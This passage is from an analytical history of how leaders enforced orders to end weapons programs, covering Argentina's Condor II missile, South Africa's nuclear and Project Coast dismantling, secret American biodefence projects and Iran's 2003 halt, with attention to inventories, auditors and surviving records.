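He was in no position to know that. In January 1991 the air force followed his instructions, under protest, and showed a dozen American officials around the program's sites. The officials saw mobile launchers and a solid-fuel plant, and left unconvinced that the work had ended. Guido Di Tella, by then foreign minister, told an adviser to Bush's national security staff that the Argentine government did not know what was happening to the missile. He could not guarantee that anyone was destroying the parts.

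The officers objected openly. Some argued that destroying the components would be treason under the military code, and the justice minister had to write a memorandum rejecting this. Ernesto Crespo, a former air force chief who took credit for the project, said that giving it up would make Argentina a "banana republic". Menem had Juliá put him under house arrest for 30 days. In May 1991, Argentine generals stopped American observers from inspecting the main factory, at Falda del Carmen near Córdoba, although Menem had approved the visit.

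Menem's ministers disagreed as well. On May 6, 1991, Menem said publicly that the missile was totally deactivated, but the Defense Ministry announced the same day that it had not yet decided whether to deactivate it.

### The decree and the inventory

The ministers argued for 43 days before Menem signed Decree 995/91 on May 28. Its title in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial, *Decreto Nacional Nº 995/91*, 1991) refers only to the creation of a National Space Activities Commission (CONAE). The decree abolished the old commission and placed the new one directly under the president, with the foreign minister in charge of its board.

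Two articles of Menem's decree dealt with the Condor II missile. Article 7 gave the Defense Ministry 30 days to produce a complete inventory of three named sites, whose contents would go to a new custodian outside the air force, CONAE. Article 8 required the government to deactivate, dismantle, convert or leave unused every part of the missile, so as to make its cancellation "complete and irreversible". Nixon's order on toxins, by contrast, had named no sites and had not asked the CIA for an inventory.

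The decree still had two weaknesses. The Defense Ministry could not count the parts without help from the air force, which obstructed the inventory into early 1992. Because Article 8 allowed conversion to peaceful uses, officials could also keep equipment while saying they were complying. The president of CONAE said that August that "no one has talked about destroying anything".

At the end of 1991 Di Tella told Menem that the air force was unwilling to dismantle the missile. The defense minister handed Falda del Carmen to CONAE in a secret ceremony on February 11, 1992, more than eight months after the decree. The government still did not know what missiles it had. In June the Defense Ministry denied a report that the air force was hiding two nearly complete missiles, but the Foreign Ministry confirmed that two armed Condors still existed.

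### The missing parts

In January 1993 Argentina shipped 41 containers of missile parts to Rota, Spain, on their way to the United States for destruction. NTI's entries for the departure and the arrival both list 14 engines, but the first lists 30 airframes and the second lists 17. The entries draw on different newspapers, so the difference may be a reporting error, and a reliable inventory would have shown whether it was.

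The Americans said that important components were missing. In March their ambassador, Terence Todman, asked Juliá about them, and Juliá said the Condor II had never had a computerized guidance system. Six months later the government presented two electronic guidance systems and three computers, along with launching equipment and a tower. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) said hard-line air force officers had been withholding the parts.

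Juliá was therefore wrong about the guidance equipment, whether he was lying or his own officers had misled him. But the Americans may have been wrong about the "intelligent warhead" that Todman had also asked for. The defense minister said it had never existed, and it was not among the parts Argentina handed over in September.

A new defense minister, Oscar Camilión, declared the dismantling "all finished". American officials disagreed, because Falda del Carmen still held an X-ray machine, a solid-fuel grinder and a mixer that were on their list. They were also waiting for drawings and software. Argentina wanted to store the machines until it knew whether the factory could be put to peaceful use. Opposition legislators had argued that a sovereign country was entitled to a solid-fuel plant under international safeguards.

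Even an honest inventory of the air force's sites would have missed some parts, because they had left Argentina before Menem could order one. Camilión acknowledged that the country had exported 14 engines to Egypt and said he did not know whether they had stayed there. In August 1993 United Nations inspectors found two engines in Iraq with serial numbers from Falda del Carmen.

Argentina announced in 1991 that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines and applied to join. It became a member in November 1993, not in 1991 as FAS states.

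### What each leader controlled

| | Bhutto, 1988 to 1990 | Menem, 1989 to 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Had promised the generals not to touch the army's | Could decline to replace foreign money that had run out |
| Appointments | The president chose the army chief and could dismiss her | Could replace ministers and commanders |
| Physical sites | The army guarded the enrichment plant | The air force held the factory until February 1992 |
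| Information | Depended on the president, the army chief and foreign governments | Depended on the air force and foreign governments |

Menem was almost as badly informed as Bhutto and for two years knew little about what was happening at Falda del Carmen. Unlike her, he had the authority to act on what he learned. He could punish a general, abolish the commission that held the missile's assets and create another that answered to him. Control of information matters a great deal in the principal-agent problem, but a leader who lacks it can still prevail if he stays in office and can repeat the order.

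He was also lucky that the program was short of money. Egypt and Iraq had withdrawn by the autumn of 1989, and Juliá told the Pentagon that September that work on guidance had already stopped for lack of funds. Argentine officers could hide parts, but they could not easily continue an expensive development program. Pakistan's generals, by contrast, had a budget that the prime minister had promised not to touch.

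Menem kept Juliá as head of the resisting air force throughout, just as Yeltsin kept the men who had run the Soviet biological program. Menem may have succeeded where Yeltsin failed partly because he returned to the issue each time the Americans complained. In December 1990 he had also used loyal troops to crush an army rebellion in less than a day, which may have shown the air force how much defiance he would tolerate.

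The officers and engineers had something to gain from giving way. In May 1992 Juliá announced that Argentina would buy 40 Skyhawk aircraft from the United States. No document in NTI's chronology describes the sale as compensation for giving up the missile, but a service that wanted American planes had a reason to stop quarreling with Washington. Some of the engineers found other work. In 1996 a team of 20, most of whom had worked on the Condor, built a small Argentine satellite.

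### Why foreigners knew more

Like Bhutto, Cavallo and Di Tella learned about their own country's weapon from an American official. Cavallo recalled a meeting at which the US secretary of state, James Baker, read out a memorandum by American intelligence agencies about the Condor. It was the first briefing on the missile that Di Tella, then ambassador to Washington, had received. NTI places the meeting in late 1991, but it must have happened earlier, because Cavallo was no longer foreign minister by then.

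An agency can hide a program from its own government more easily than from the countries where it buys equipment. The Condor depended on companies from West Germany, Italy, France, Spain, Switzerland and Austria, according to NTI. The Argentine air force had no authority over prosecutors and intelligence officers in those countries, who could question suppliers and read their contracts. In 1989 American prosecutors were pursuing a man in California for smuggling restricted technology to the Egyptian and Iraqi side of the project.

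Foreign governments also look for secret weapons programs that a country's own leader may never think to look for. The United States employs people to watch other countries' weapons programs. A prime minister usually relies on the armed forces for information about weapons, and if they are hiding something, she has nobody else to ask. The Soviet case was similar in that Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain, not Gorbachev, about Biopreparat.

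A leader can rarely check such information, and foreign intelligence is sometimes wrong. In June 1990 the CIA feared that Argentina and Egypt would continue the Condor missile program through Iraq. Pentagon officials said in August 1991 that Argentina was still developing the missile, though the evidence from that period points more to officers hiding parts and delaying an inventory than to new development. In August 1992 American officials could only speculate whether the missing guidance systems were in Iraq or held by the Argentine air force.

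A foreign government also chooses what to share. Reagan's officials played down what they knew about Pakistan when they needed its help, so a Pakistani leader who relied on them would have learned less from them in those years. Using foreign evidence against one's own officers is also politically dangerous. After the January 1991 tour, one Argentine politician accused Todman of sending CIA agents instead of technicians.

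### What the pressure achieved

American pressure on Argentina was specific and lasted four years. In September 1990, an embassy official told the old space commission that there would be no joint satellite launch until Argentina clarified the status of the Condor. After Cavallo moved to the Economy Ministry, he concluded that the country could not get help with its debts while it kept the missile. The United States later offered to sponsor Argentina for the MTCR if it surrendered the sensitive parts. American experts also inspected the factory and kept a list of what was missing. This gave Menem a kind of outside verifier, though the experts worked for another government, while South Africa's auditor worked for South Africa's own.

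Robert Walpole, an American intelligence official, told the Senate in 1999 that these efforts had "worked extremely well". He was judging a policy he had helped to carry out, and the missile program was already short of money when the pressure intensified. The Americans' clearest achievement was getting Argentina to give up the leftover engines, airframes and guidance systems, which its officers might otherwise have kept for another president. Alfonsín called the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture". Blinder accepts that Menem's policy made Argentina more trustworthy abroad, but argues that it left the country more dependent on foreign technology.

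The United States' main threat against Pakistan was to cut off aid, and it had let earlier broken promises pass. Pakistan's generals also faced a hostile neighbor with a nuclear program, while Argentina had restored relations with Britain in February 1990. Bush stopped certifying Pakistan in October 1990, two months after Bhutto, who had made the promise, left office. The loss of aid fell on the whole country rather than on whoever had restarted enrichment.

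## Destruction with and without an outside auditor: South Africa's two secret programs

Menem relied on American experts to find out what his air force was hiding. F. W. de Klerk, who became president of South Africa in September 1989, appointed his own auditor to watch the dismantling of the country's nuclear weapons, but he appointed none for Project Coast, the military's secret chemical and biological program.

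President F.W. de Klerk signed the order to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons on February 26, 1990, and the military's briefing paper for him on Project Coast is dated exactly four weeks later. International inspectors eventually confirmed that the nuclear weapons were gone, but no outsider has independently established what happened to Project Coast's chemicals, bacteria and technical records.

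### Six nuclear weapons

South Africa had completed six nuclear devices, according to Stumpf (1995). Waldo Stumpf chaired the committee that dismantled them, so he was describing his own work. The state arms company, Armscor, built most of the devices, and the Atomic Energy Corporation supplied the highly enriched uranium. The military controlled access to the finished weapons. The South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990) set out how to remove them from their vaults.

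De Klerk asked for a plan to dismantle the nuclear weapons soon after taking office and approved it in principle in November 1989. Stumpf explains that the threat from Soviet-backed forces in Angola had faded and that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now offered diplomatic advantages. De Klerk gave the job to a committee of officials from all three organizations and confirmed his instructions in the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990).

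Technicians began dismantling the first device in July 1990. They removed the uranium from each weapon, melted it down and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. South Africa joined the treaty on July 10, 1991. Stumpf says it had fully dismantled its deterrent by then, but by his own dates the last of the bomb uranium did not arrive until the night of September 5, eight weeks later.

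The independent auditor of the entire process was Wynand Mouton, whom Stumpf calls only "an eminent retired academic". Stumpf does not say how Mouton worked or whether he found anything wrong. The audit was as secret as the dismantling. Foreign governments could not have relied on it at the time because they did not officially know there were any weapons to dismantle.

### What the inspectors could check

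Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, arrived in November 1991 to verify South Africa's list of nuclear material and facilities. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the weapons and invited the agency to examine the old program. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the agency then added nuclear weapons experts to its team.

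The inspectors never saw an intact bomb, but they could check whether the uranium added up. Uranium-235 (U-235) doesn't disappear in an enrichment plant, so

U-235 put in = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the waste + losses.

If the plant's records showed more going in than the other three terms could explain, South Africa might have hidden some of its product.

This calculation was difficult in practice. Stumpf says that the waste, stored in over 270 cylinders, held far more U-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, and that nobody had measured the waste accurately because it was worth so little. If the waste held three times as much U-235 as the bomb uranium (an invented figure), a 5% error in measuring it would equal 15% of the bomb uranium, nearly enough for one of the six devices. The inspectors spent 21 months comparing the declared output with the plant's operating records.

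The IAEA's members accepted the result in September 1993. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the six weapons and a partly built seventh, according to South African History Online, which adds that some researchers still doubt the country disclosed all its highly enriched uranium.

The weapon designs were harder to check. According to Nonproarchive's *South Africa* (2023), South Africa said it had destroyed all the program's components, including drawings and computer software. Harris points out in *South Africa nuclear weapons and secrecy* that there is evidence that some relevant records survived. Some must have, because the inspectors could not have reconstructed the plant's output without them. If a government destroys all its records to prove that it has given up a weapon, it also removes the evidence that would let others believe it.

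### What de Klerk was told about Project Coast

The military started Project Coast in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor. Front companies with no visible link to the armed forces did the work. Delta G Scientific made chemicals, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) worked on bacteria and poisons. *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) is the fullest account. Chandré Gould had investigated the program for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), which examined human rights abuses under apartheid.

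Scientists from the companies told the TRC in 1998, and a criminal court later, that they had made covert weapons for killing individuals. The briefing paper Basson wrote for de Klerk in March 1990 described work on tear gas and incapacitants (drugs that disable people without killing them) but did not mention the covert weapons. Basson said RRL was producing organisms to develop protection and treatment. De Klerk banned work on lethal chemical agents but allowed work on tear gas and incapacitants to continue.

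De Klerk wrote in his memoirs that the security forces had kept a great deal from him. Gould finds this plausible because he and the military were on bad terms, but she acknowledges that he may have received information that nobody wrote down. She also believes that the program supplied more assassination weapons to the police and military between 1989 and 1991. If it handed over any lethal chemicals made after the briefing, it was defying his ban. The ban did not cover biological agents, however, and the South African government has since maintained that the scientists' offensive biological work was unauthorized.

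In November 1992, facing evidence that soldiers were involved in political killings, de Klerk appointed General Pierre Steyn to investigate the armed forces. Steyn reported orally a month later. A staff paper for his inquiry described some senior commanders as "trapped in the momentum of activities of the past". It also alleged that a suspected chemical attack on troops in Mozambique in January 1992 had been a South African training exercise. A three-man United Nations team had been unable to agree whether the troops' symptoms came from a chemical or from heat and thirst.

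De Klerk ordered 23 officers, including Basson, into early retirement. Basson's dismissal took effect on March 31, 1993, but the military immediately rehired him for a year, leaving him in charge of the remaining work of closing Project Coast, the program he had built.

### A well-written order to destroy the chemicals

In January 1993, de Klerk's defense minister, Eugene Louw, gave the military the documented order to destroy its chemical incapacitants. South Africa was about to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Louw's order included two safeguards that Nixon's order on toxins had lacked. A police officer was to supervise the destruction, and the chief of the Defence Force was to keep samples until the police laboratory had tested them.

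Neither safeguard worked as Louw intended. Basson told Project Coast's management committee on January 29 that the police had not wanted to be involved, so an officer from military counterintelligence had taken their place. He said an air force plane had dropped the chemicals into the sea off Cape Agulhas. The Convention forbids dumping at sea, though it was not yet in force.

Basson also said that the officer had taken random samples from the drums. But the officer wrote in his certificate, dated two months after the flight, that military intelligence had decided against sampling because it might attract attention. On the day the officer signed the certificate, Basson gave him samples that Basson said came from the drums. The police laboratory found the expected drugs in the samples it received, but only Basson could say where they had come from.

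The quantities also changed. Gould reproduces the figures from a stock letter and from the certificate.

| Substance | In stock, November 1992 | Destroyed, according to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, a drug that causes delirium | 1,000 kg | 980 kg |
| Methaqualone, a sedative | 500 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Cocaine | 30 kg | 37 kg |
| MDMA (Ecstasy) | Not listed | 912.5 kg |

Basson said he had bought more methaqualone in Croatia, which could explain the second row. Prosecutors later argued that the purchase was a cover for fraud, but the judge disagreed.

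The chemist who made the MDMA testified that he had produced one batch of 50 to 70 kilograms and another of 912 kilograms, but the MDMA figure on the certificate matches only the second. Some time after March 1993, a pharmacist filled a million capsules with a substance that the police identified as MDMA. Gould concludes that the military probably did not destroy the MDMA as it reported. But the smaller batch alone could have filled a million capsules with 50 to 70 milligrams each. The capsules therefore show that the certificate was incomplete, but the flight could still have dumped everything listed on it.

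In 1997, when prosecutors asked the air force about the flight, it had no flight plan or passenger list. The trial judge still accepted that the chemicals were at the bottom of the sea. There is no certificate of destruction for RRL's bacteria, not even a disputed one like the one for the chemicals. One scientist said he had given the collection to a colleague who he believed would destroy it.

### Thirteen disks and four trunks

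In 1993 the management committee decided to copy Project Coast's technical data onto optical disks and destroy the paper records. The work went to a company owned by Philip Mijburgh, who had run Delta G. General Niel Knobel, the military's surgeon general and Basson's superior, told the TRC that he had received 13 disks. Colonel Ben Steyn (not the General Steyn who led the inquiry) confirmed this at Basson's trial.

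In April 1994 the American and British ambassadors told de Klerk they were worried that other countries, particularly Libya, might acquire the information. He replied that it was a national asset and that he would not destroy it before consulting the next government. According to Knobel, he and de Klerk arranged to keep the disks in a small safe inside a larger one. The keys and combinations were divided so that the president, Knobel and Ben Steyn all had to be present to open the safes.

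The double safe protected one set of copies. In 1995 the committee told Knobel to make sure the paper originals were gone. He asked Basson, who assured him they were. Helms had accepted the same kind of assurance about the CIA's toxin.

On January 29, 1997, narcotics detectives arrested Basson in a Pretoria park after an alleged sale of Ecstasy. Intelligence agents already watching his home followed a bag that a woman had carried out of it to a house owned by one of his associates. Detectives found two trunks of Project Coast documents there, and investigators received two more in May. The trunks held technical papers from both front companies. Some RRL scientists later told Gould in interviews that they had also kept their own reports.

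### What the trial decided

Basson's trial opened in October 1999 with 64 charges, ranging from fraud and drug offenses to murder. The judge soon dropped six of them, partly because they concerned crimes committed outside South Africa. He heard 153 witnesses for the prosecution and only Basson for the defense. On April 11, 2002, he acquitted Basson of all the remaining charges.

The verdict does not show that the program was harmless, because the judge believed soldiers who described murdering prisoners, although he thought they had falsely accused Basson of supplying the drugs. He also acquitted Basson of illegally possessing the documents in the trunks, because Basson denied that they were his and the state could not prove otherwise. The papers survived, but the trial did not establish who disobeyed the instruction to destroy them. In September 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled that the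 judge had been wrong to drop the charges about crimes abroad, but prosecutors did not try Basson again.

The TRC had reached harsher conclusions than the court, but it tested its evidence less thoroughly. It had about three months to investigate and called only 11 witnesses. Basson's legal challenges delayed his testimony until the last day the commission's human rights committee could sit.

### Whether the auditor made the difference

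Mouton's audit may explain the contrast, but the two programs also differed in many other ways. Nuclear material is relatively easy to account for, as the IAEA's work showed, while bacteria are hard to account for because they multiply. One cell that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so an inspector who finds that a laboratory has destroyed 99 of its 100 vials has learned very little.

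This difference explains the uncertainty about RRL's bacteria but not about the chemicals. Somebody could have weighed and sampled the drums, and the minister had ordered the sampling. The drums could also have been checked in one place, since they supposedly all fitted on one plane. The chemicals are the fairest comparison with the bombs, and the process failed at the step the outside witness was supposed to observe. That failure is the best evidence that an auditor like Mouton would have helped.

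The front companies made everything except the chemicals harder to control. RRL and Delta G were privatized in 1990 and 1991, before the order to destroy the stocks, so the state no longer owned the laboratories or employed the scientists. Three state bodies had custody of the nuclear program. When Armscor returned uranium, the Atomic Energy Corporation had to receive it, and each could notice if the other's figures were wrong. In Project Coast, Basson bought chemicals, reported their destruction and supplied the samples meant to prove it.

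Project Coast had state auditors, but they were checking whether the military had spent its money properly. Their independence was of little use for checking the weapons, which nobody had asked them to examine. The state auditor's office approved a request from Basson and Knobel to destroy project papers in 1990, and the auditor-general attended the meeting that agreed to sell the companies. A forensic auditor later concluded that about 86 million rand had passed through accounts that Basson had never disclosed to his superiors, which suggests that the state auditors struggled even to check the spending.

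De Klerk's motives may matter most. He wanted the benefits of joining the nuclear treaty, and he knew that inspectors would follow. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and his government was in no hurry to disclose its chemical work. Louw had agreed in January 1993 to keep the military's tear gas secret. On March 31, a week after de Klerk's speech about the bombs, Project Coast's committee decided that South Africa should deny having chemical weapons until the tear gas work was finished.

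A leader is more likely to appoint an auditor if he already knows what he has and wants to prove that it is gone. Mouton's appointment may therefore have been partly a result of the conditions that made the nuclear case succeed. De Klerk had less reason to appoint an auditor for Project Coast, because Basson had told him that it contained little that needed destroying. Two cases are too few to measure how much Mouton added. He probably mattered less than de Klerk's determination and the uranium accounts, but an auditor would have mattered more on Project Coast's disposal flight.

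### Why knowledge outlasts the weapon

A single surviving copy of a document preserves all of its information, whereas destroying five of six bombs removes most of an arsenal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 scientists each have a copy of a technical report, and that each independently has a 95% chance of obeying an order to destroy it. The chance that all of them destroy their copies is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the information can survive even if most of the scientists obey.

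Copies are also harder to detect than missing uranium, which shows up as a difference between two totals that an inspector can investigate. If a scientist photocopies a report and returns the original, the files look complete. The transfer to disks may have made this problem worse, since it created a new set of copies while some of the old papers survived. Gould could not establish how many sets of disks exist. An order to delete an AI system would face the same difficulty with its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the system.

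Living cultures can be copied too. In 2002 Daan Goosen, RRL's first managing director, tried to sell bacteria and his own services to the United States through a retired South African general and a former CIA agent. The intermediaries at first asked for $200 million and offered 189 strains of anthrax. RRL's former head of microbiology said its collection had never held more than 45, only one of them virulent. But Goosen provided a sample of genetically modified bacteria, which a courier took to America inside a toothpaste tube. The *Washington Post* reported that tests at Fort Detrick found that it was exactly what he had described. The FBI declined to buy the rest and told the South African police, who made no arrests. This account relies mainly on the newspaper's reporting and on the intermediaries' correspondence, which Gould cites.

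Some of the knowledge was only in people's heads. After 1993 two former Project Coast scientists met Syrian officers in Johannesburg to discuss chemical and biological warfare. One of them, André Immelman, told Gould that the Syrians did not contact him again. Basson's trips to Libya worried the American and British governments so much that they urged South Africa to put him back under military control. President Nelson Mandela's government rehired him as a cardiologist in 1995, and the South African press ridiculed it for doing so.

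South Africa's bomb designers also kept their knowledge, but they could not build a weapon without highly enriched uranium, which takes a large plant to produce and which the IAEA now monitored. A microbiologist needs much less to make a biological weapon. When a weapon requires a scarce material, a government can control the material and worry less about copies of the information.

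## Work that continues as defence or research: American biodefence projects and Iran after 2003

A secret agency can keep working with a banned weapon without hiding it, because most weapons bans allow some research for defensive or peaceful purposes. If the agency decides for itself what counts as defense, it can continue much of its sensitive work while assuring its leader that it obeys. In 1970 Nathan Gordon and two colleagues in a small branch of the CIA persuaded themselves that shellfish toxin was an exempt chemical. By the late 1990s the CIA and the Pentagon had lawyers to make such judgments, and the lawyers' conclusions were much harder to dismiss.

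### Three American projects

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on germ weapons in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The CIA ran the first, Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet bomblets, small bombs that release germs as a mist, and wanted to know how well they worked. Its spies could not find one to buy, so it had a replica built and tested at Battelle, a contractor in Ohio. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb. The testers used harmless substitutes for germs.

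The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, ran a project called Bacchus in 1999 and 2000. Its staff built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do the same without any government noticing. The plant made two pounds of harmless bacteria that stood in for anthrax, according to *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (Enemark, 2006).

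Project Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, included a plan to copy a modified strain of anthrax. Russian scientists had published findings in 1997 that the strain overcame their own vaccine in hamsters. They promised the Americans a sample but never sent one, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the vaccine it was giving its soldiers would work against the strain. It planned to make a gram or less. Enemark writes as if the Americans had already made the strain in early 2001, but officials told the *Times* that September that the National Security Council had yet to give final approval. Leitenberg, in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, dates the Defense Department's approval to mid-October.

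President George W. Bush's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, acknowledged the research and said it complied with international agreements, RFE/RL (2001) reported. But the accounts of what happened inside the government come mostly from anonymous officials, and Enemark warns that the three journalists appear to be the only public source on the named projects.

### What the lawyers concluded and the White House knew

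The CIA's lawyers approved Clear Vision because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had started. Some of President Bill Clinton's aides doubted that the knowledge was worth the risk, so a White House lawyer led a review by several departments. The review concluded that the project did not violate the Biological Weapons Convention, but Leitenberg says that a legal adviser at the State Department dissented.

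Officials argued about it again after the tests, and this time they reached no consensus. A State Department official held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA insisted it had the authority to run such tests but ended the project in Clinton's last year in office.

The Pentagon's projects received less outside scrutiny, and its own lawyers approved the anthrax plan. Former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had reported the Nevada factory to the White House or briefed Clinton on the programs, despite his intense interest in germ weapons. The CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, said the agency had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the appropriate congressional committees. Both accounts can be true, because Harlow was speaking only for the CIA, and his statement would be true even if the briefings came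 after the work began.

Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, argues that agencies should not judge their own compliance with the Convention, because their lawyers may be pressured to find loopholes when the agency has money and staff at stake. He proposes a board drawn from several departments. A roughly similar group reviewed Clear Vision and let it continue. But the review began after the CIA had started work, so finding the project illegal might have meant that the United States was already breaking a treaty. Reviewers consulted before a project starts can reject it without accusing anyone of a violation.

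According to Leitenberg, the Army's institute for research on infectious diseases had decided against repeating the Russian anthrax work because it might infringe the Convention. The CIA drew up plans to copy the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was turning it into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency then took over the project. When each agency may interpret a ban for itself, a proposal that one agency declines can still go ahead if another accepts it.

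### The legal arguments

The dispute arises from a difference between two paragraphs of the Convention's first article. The paragraph on germs and toxins has an exception for protective and other peaceful purposes. The other paragraph bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile ends, with no such exception.

Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely of the three to have broken the treaty. He reads "designed" as referring to how an object is engineered, not to what its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, said the drafters had never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. If they had, a country could have built every component of a weapon and called the work protective.

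The CIA had two reasonable answers. A device that cannot work as a bomb is arguably not a weapon, and the American criminal law on biological weapons, unlike the treaty, allows delivery systems for protective purposes. Enemark thinks this difference may have led officials to believe the project was legitimate. The textual case against Clear Vision is strong, but Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, did not treat it as decisive. He told the *Times* that the secret research, as its reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal", which is hard to reconcile with his account of the drafting unless he thought that a partial model fell short of a weapon.

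The case against Bacchus is weaker. Its bacteria were harmless and its purpose was plausibly protective. Enemark calls its legality "at best questionable" because the plant could have made enough anthrax for an attack if supplied with the right spores. But the treaty's paragraph on hardware covers equipment designed to use germs, and a fermenter only grows them. The Pentagon had also bought the parts on the open market from makers who designed them for ordinary industry.

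Most commentators found Jefferson the easiest to defend. Elisa Harris, in *Research Not to be Hidden* (2001), argued that copying the Russian strain fell within the treaty's exception. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* also treated both Pentagon projects as permissible, though it reported that many experts thought the secret experiments violated at least the spirit of the Convention. The argument against Jefferson is that a strain that defeats a vaccine is most useful to an attacker, so even a gram of it needs an unusually good explanation. The Pentagon had such an explanation, because the Russians had already published the method and refused to share the strain.

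Foreign governments had no way to test any of these explanations. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had secretly done the same work. Some of the American officials who spoke to the *Times* made a similar point about any country the United States distrusted. Even so, the disclosures drew little international reaction, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. One European official worried that the disclosures would make it easier for others to describe their own work as legitimate biodefense.

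### Whether anyone disobeyed a president

An agency can break a treaty or defy its leader without doing both. President Nixon's November 1969 order allowed research into the offensive side of germ weapons where defense required it. The study behind his decision tried to define where defense ended, describing an offensive program as one that would emphasize "work on mass production and weaponization". Projects Bacchus and Clear Vision involved small amounts of both.

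In December 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, issued tighter guidelines that limited biodefense to activities such as vulnerability studies and the development of masks, filters and detectors. Tucker says the secret projects clearly exceeded those limits. If he is right, the agencies departed from a written White House policy that no president is known to have changed, which is the best argument for calling the projects defiance. But "vulnerability studies" is a broad term. It easily covers testing whether a known strain defeats the Army's vaccine, though it fits building a bomblet much less well.

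Nobody has produced an order from Clinton or Bush that forbade any of the three projects. Clinton's staff reviewed Clear Vision and let it proceed, and Bush's administration intended to expand the research. Bacchus is best described as a failure of control rather than defiance, because the president didn't know about the work and had not prohibited it.

Officials had also come to interpret the ban more loosely over the years. In 1989 David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's infectious disease institute, told a Senate committee that the Convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or stable or to help them spread. By the mid-2000s, Enemark found, several agencies were doing or planning research in those areas. Projects could reach this point by each going slightly further than the last one approved, and a president who never saw the individual decisions would not have noticed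 the overall change.

Gordon's other defense, that the order bound only the Defense Department, also persisted. Members of the Convention file annual declarations about their biodefense work, and the United States left all three projects out. Leitenberg found that it had reported only projects of the Defense Department and its contractors, and not all of those. He also quotes a report of a November 2000 meeting in London, where British and American military officials discussed what they called non-lethal weapons. The report claimed that the relevant treaties did not apply to the American Departments of Justice and Energy, and recommended that the Pentagon make an agreement with one of them when it was barred from pursuing a promising technology. Leitenberg calls this reading of the treaties ludicrous, and it is certainly wrong, because they bind the whole country. An official who followed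 the advice could help his government break the treaties even if his own department complied.

### Iran's order to halt

Iran's own leaders imposed the ban, and its wording is not public. The Amad Plan, a secret effort to work out how to build a nuclear weapon, ran until 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Revolutionary Guards officer, led it for the Defense Ministry. In a November 2011 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described information that senior officials had issued a "halt order" late in 2003 and that the work had stopped rather abruptly. Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved, and then the equipment and workplaces were cleaned out or disposed of. Staff might close any well-run project this way, including one they expected to resume. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons program.

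American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion in their November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, which gives their joint view. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003 and that the halt had lasted at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon.

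The estimate defined the program in a footnote as weapon design, other work on turning material into a weapon, and covert conversion and enrichment of uranium. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Critics objected that obtaining the uranium is the hardest part of making a bomb, so the estimate made the halt sound larger than it was. If the footnote matches what Iran's leaders ordered, the ban never covered the enrichment plants. From 2021 Iran enriched some uranium to 60% uranium-235. That took it closer to a bomb than anything Fakhrizadeh's staff are known to have done after 2003, and the officials responsible were carrying out state policy.

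In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that "some activities" had continued afterward. These included computer modeling of such a device between 2005 and 2009. The agency found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

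The American estimate and the IAEA's assessment seem to conflict, because the modeling began two years before the Americans said the program had probably not restarted. They are compatible if a few scientists running calculations do not count as a program. An Iranian official could have used the same distinction to tell the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, that Iran was still obeying his order.

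### A team kept together after its program

According to the IAEA's 2011 report, Fakhrizadeh went on to lead a new Defense Ministry section for advanced technologies, with some of the same staff, and later headed a university tied to the ministry. In 2011 he moved to the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, usually known by its Persian initials, SPND, which he ran until his assassination in November 2020. The State Department has described SPND as the successor to the Amad Plan.

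Without a successor organization, a halted weapons program could lose most of its specialists. If 10% of them left for good each year (an invented figure), about 17% (0.9^17) would remain after the 17 years between the halt and Fakhrizadeh's death. An organization that gives them salaries, laboratories and related problems can keep most of them and train replacements. It can do this without any work on a weapon, so an inspector might find nothing forbidden.

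A government can also have a good reason to keep such a team, because unemployed weapons scientists may sell what they know, as some from South Africa's Project Coast tried to do. But SPND's people remained inside Iran's Defense Ministry, under the man who had run the weapons project. Outsiders had no regular access to them, although they did have regular access to the Soviet germ laboratories that Western governments paid to convert.

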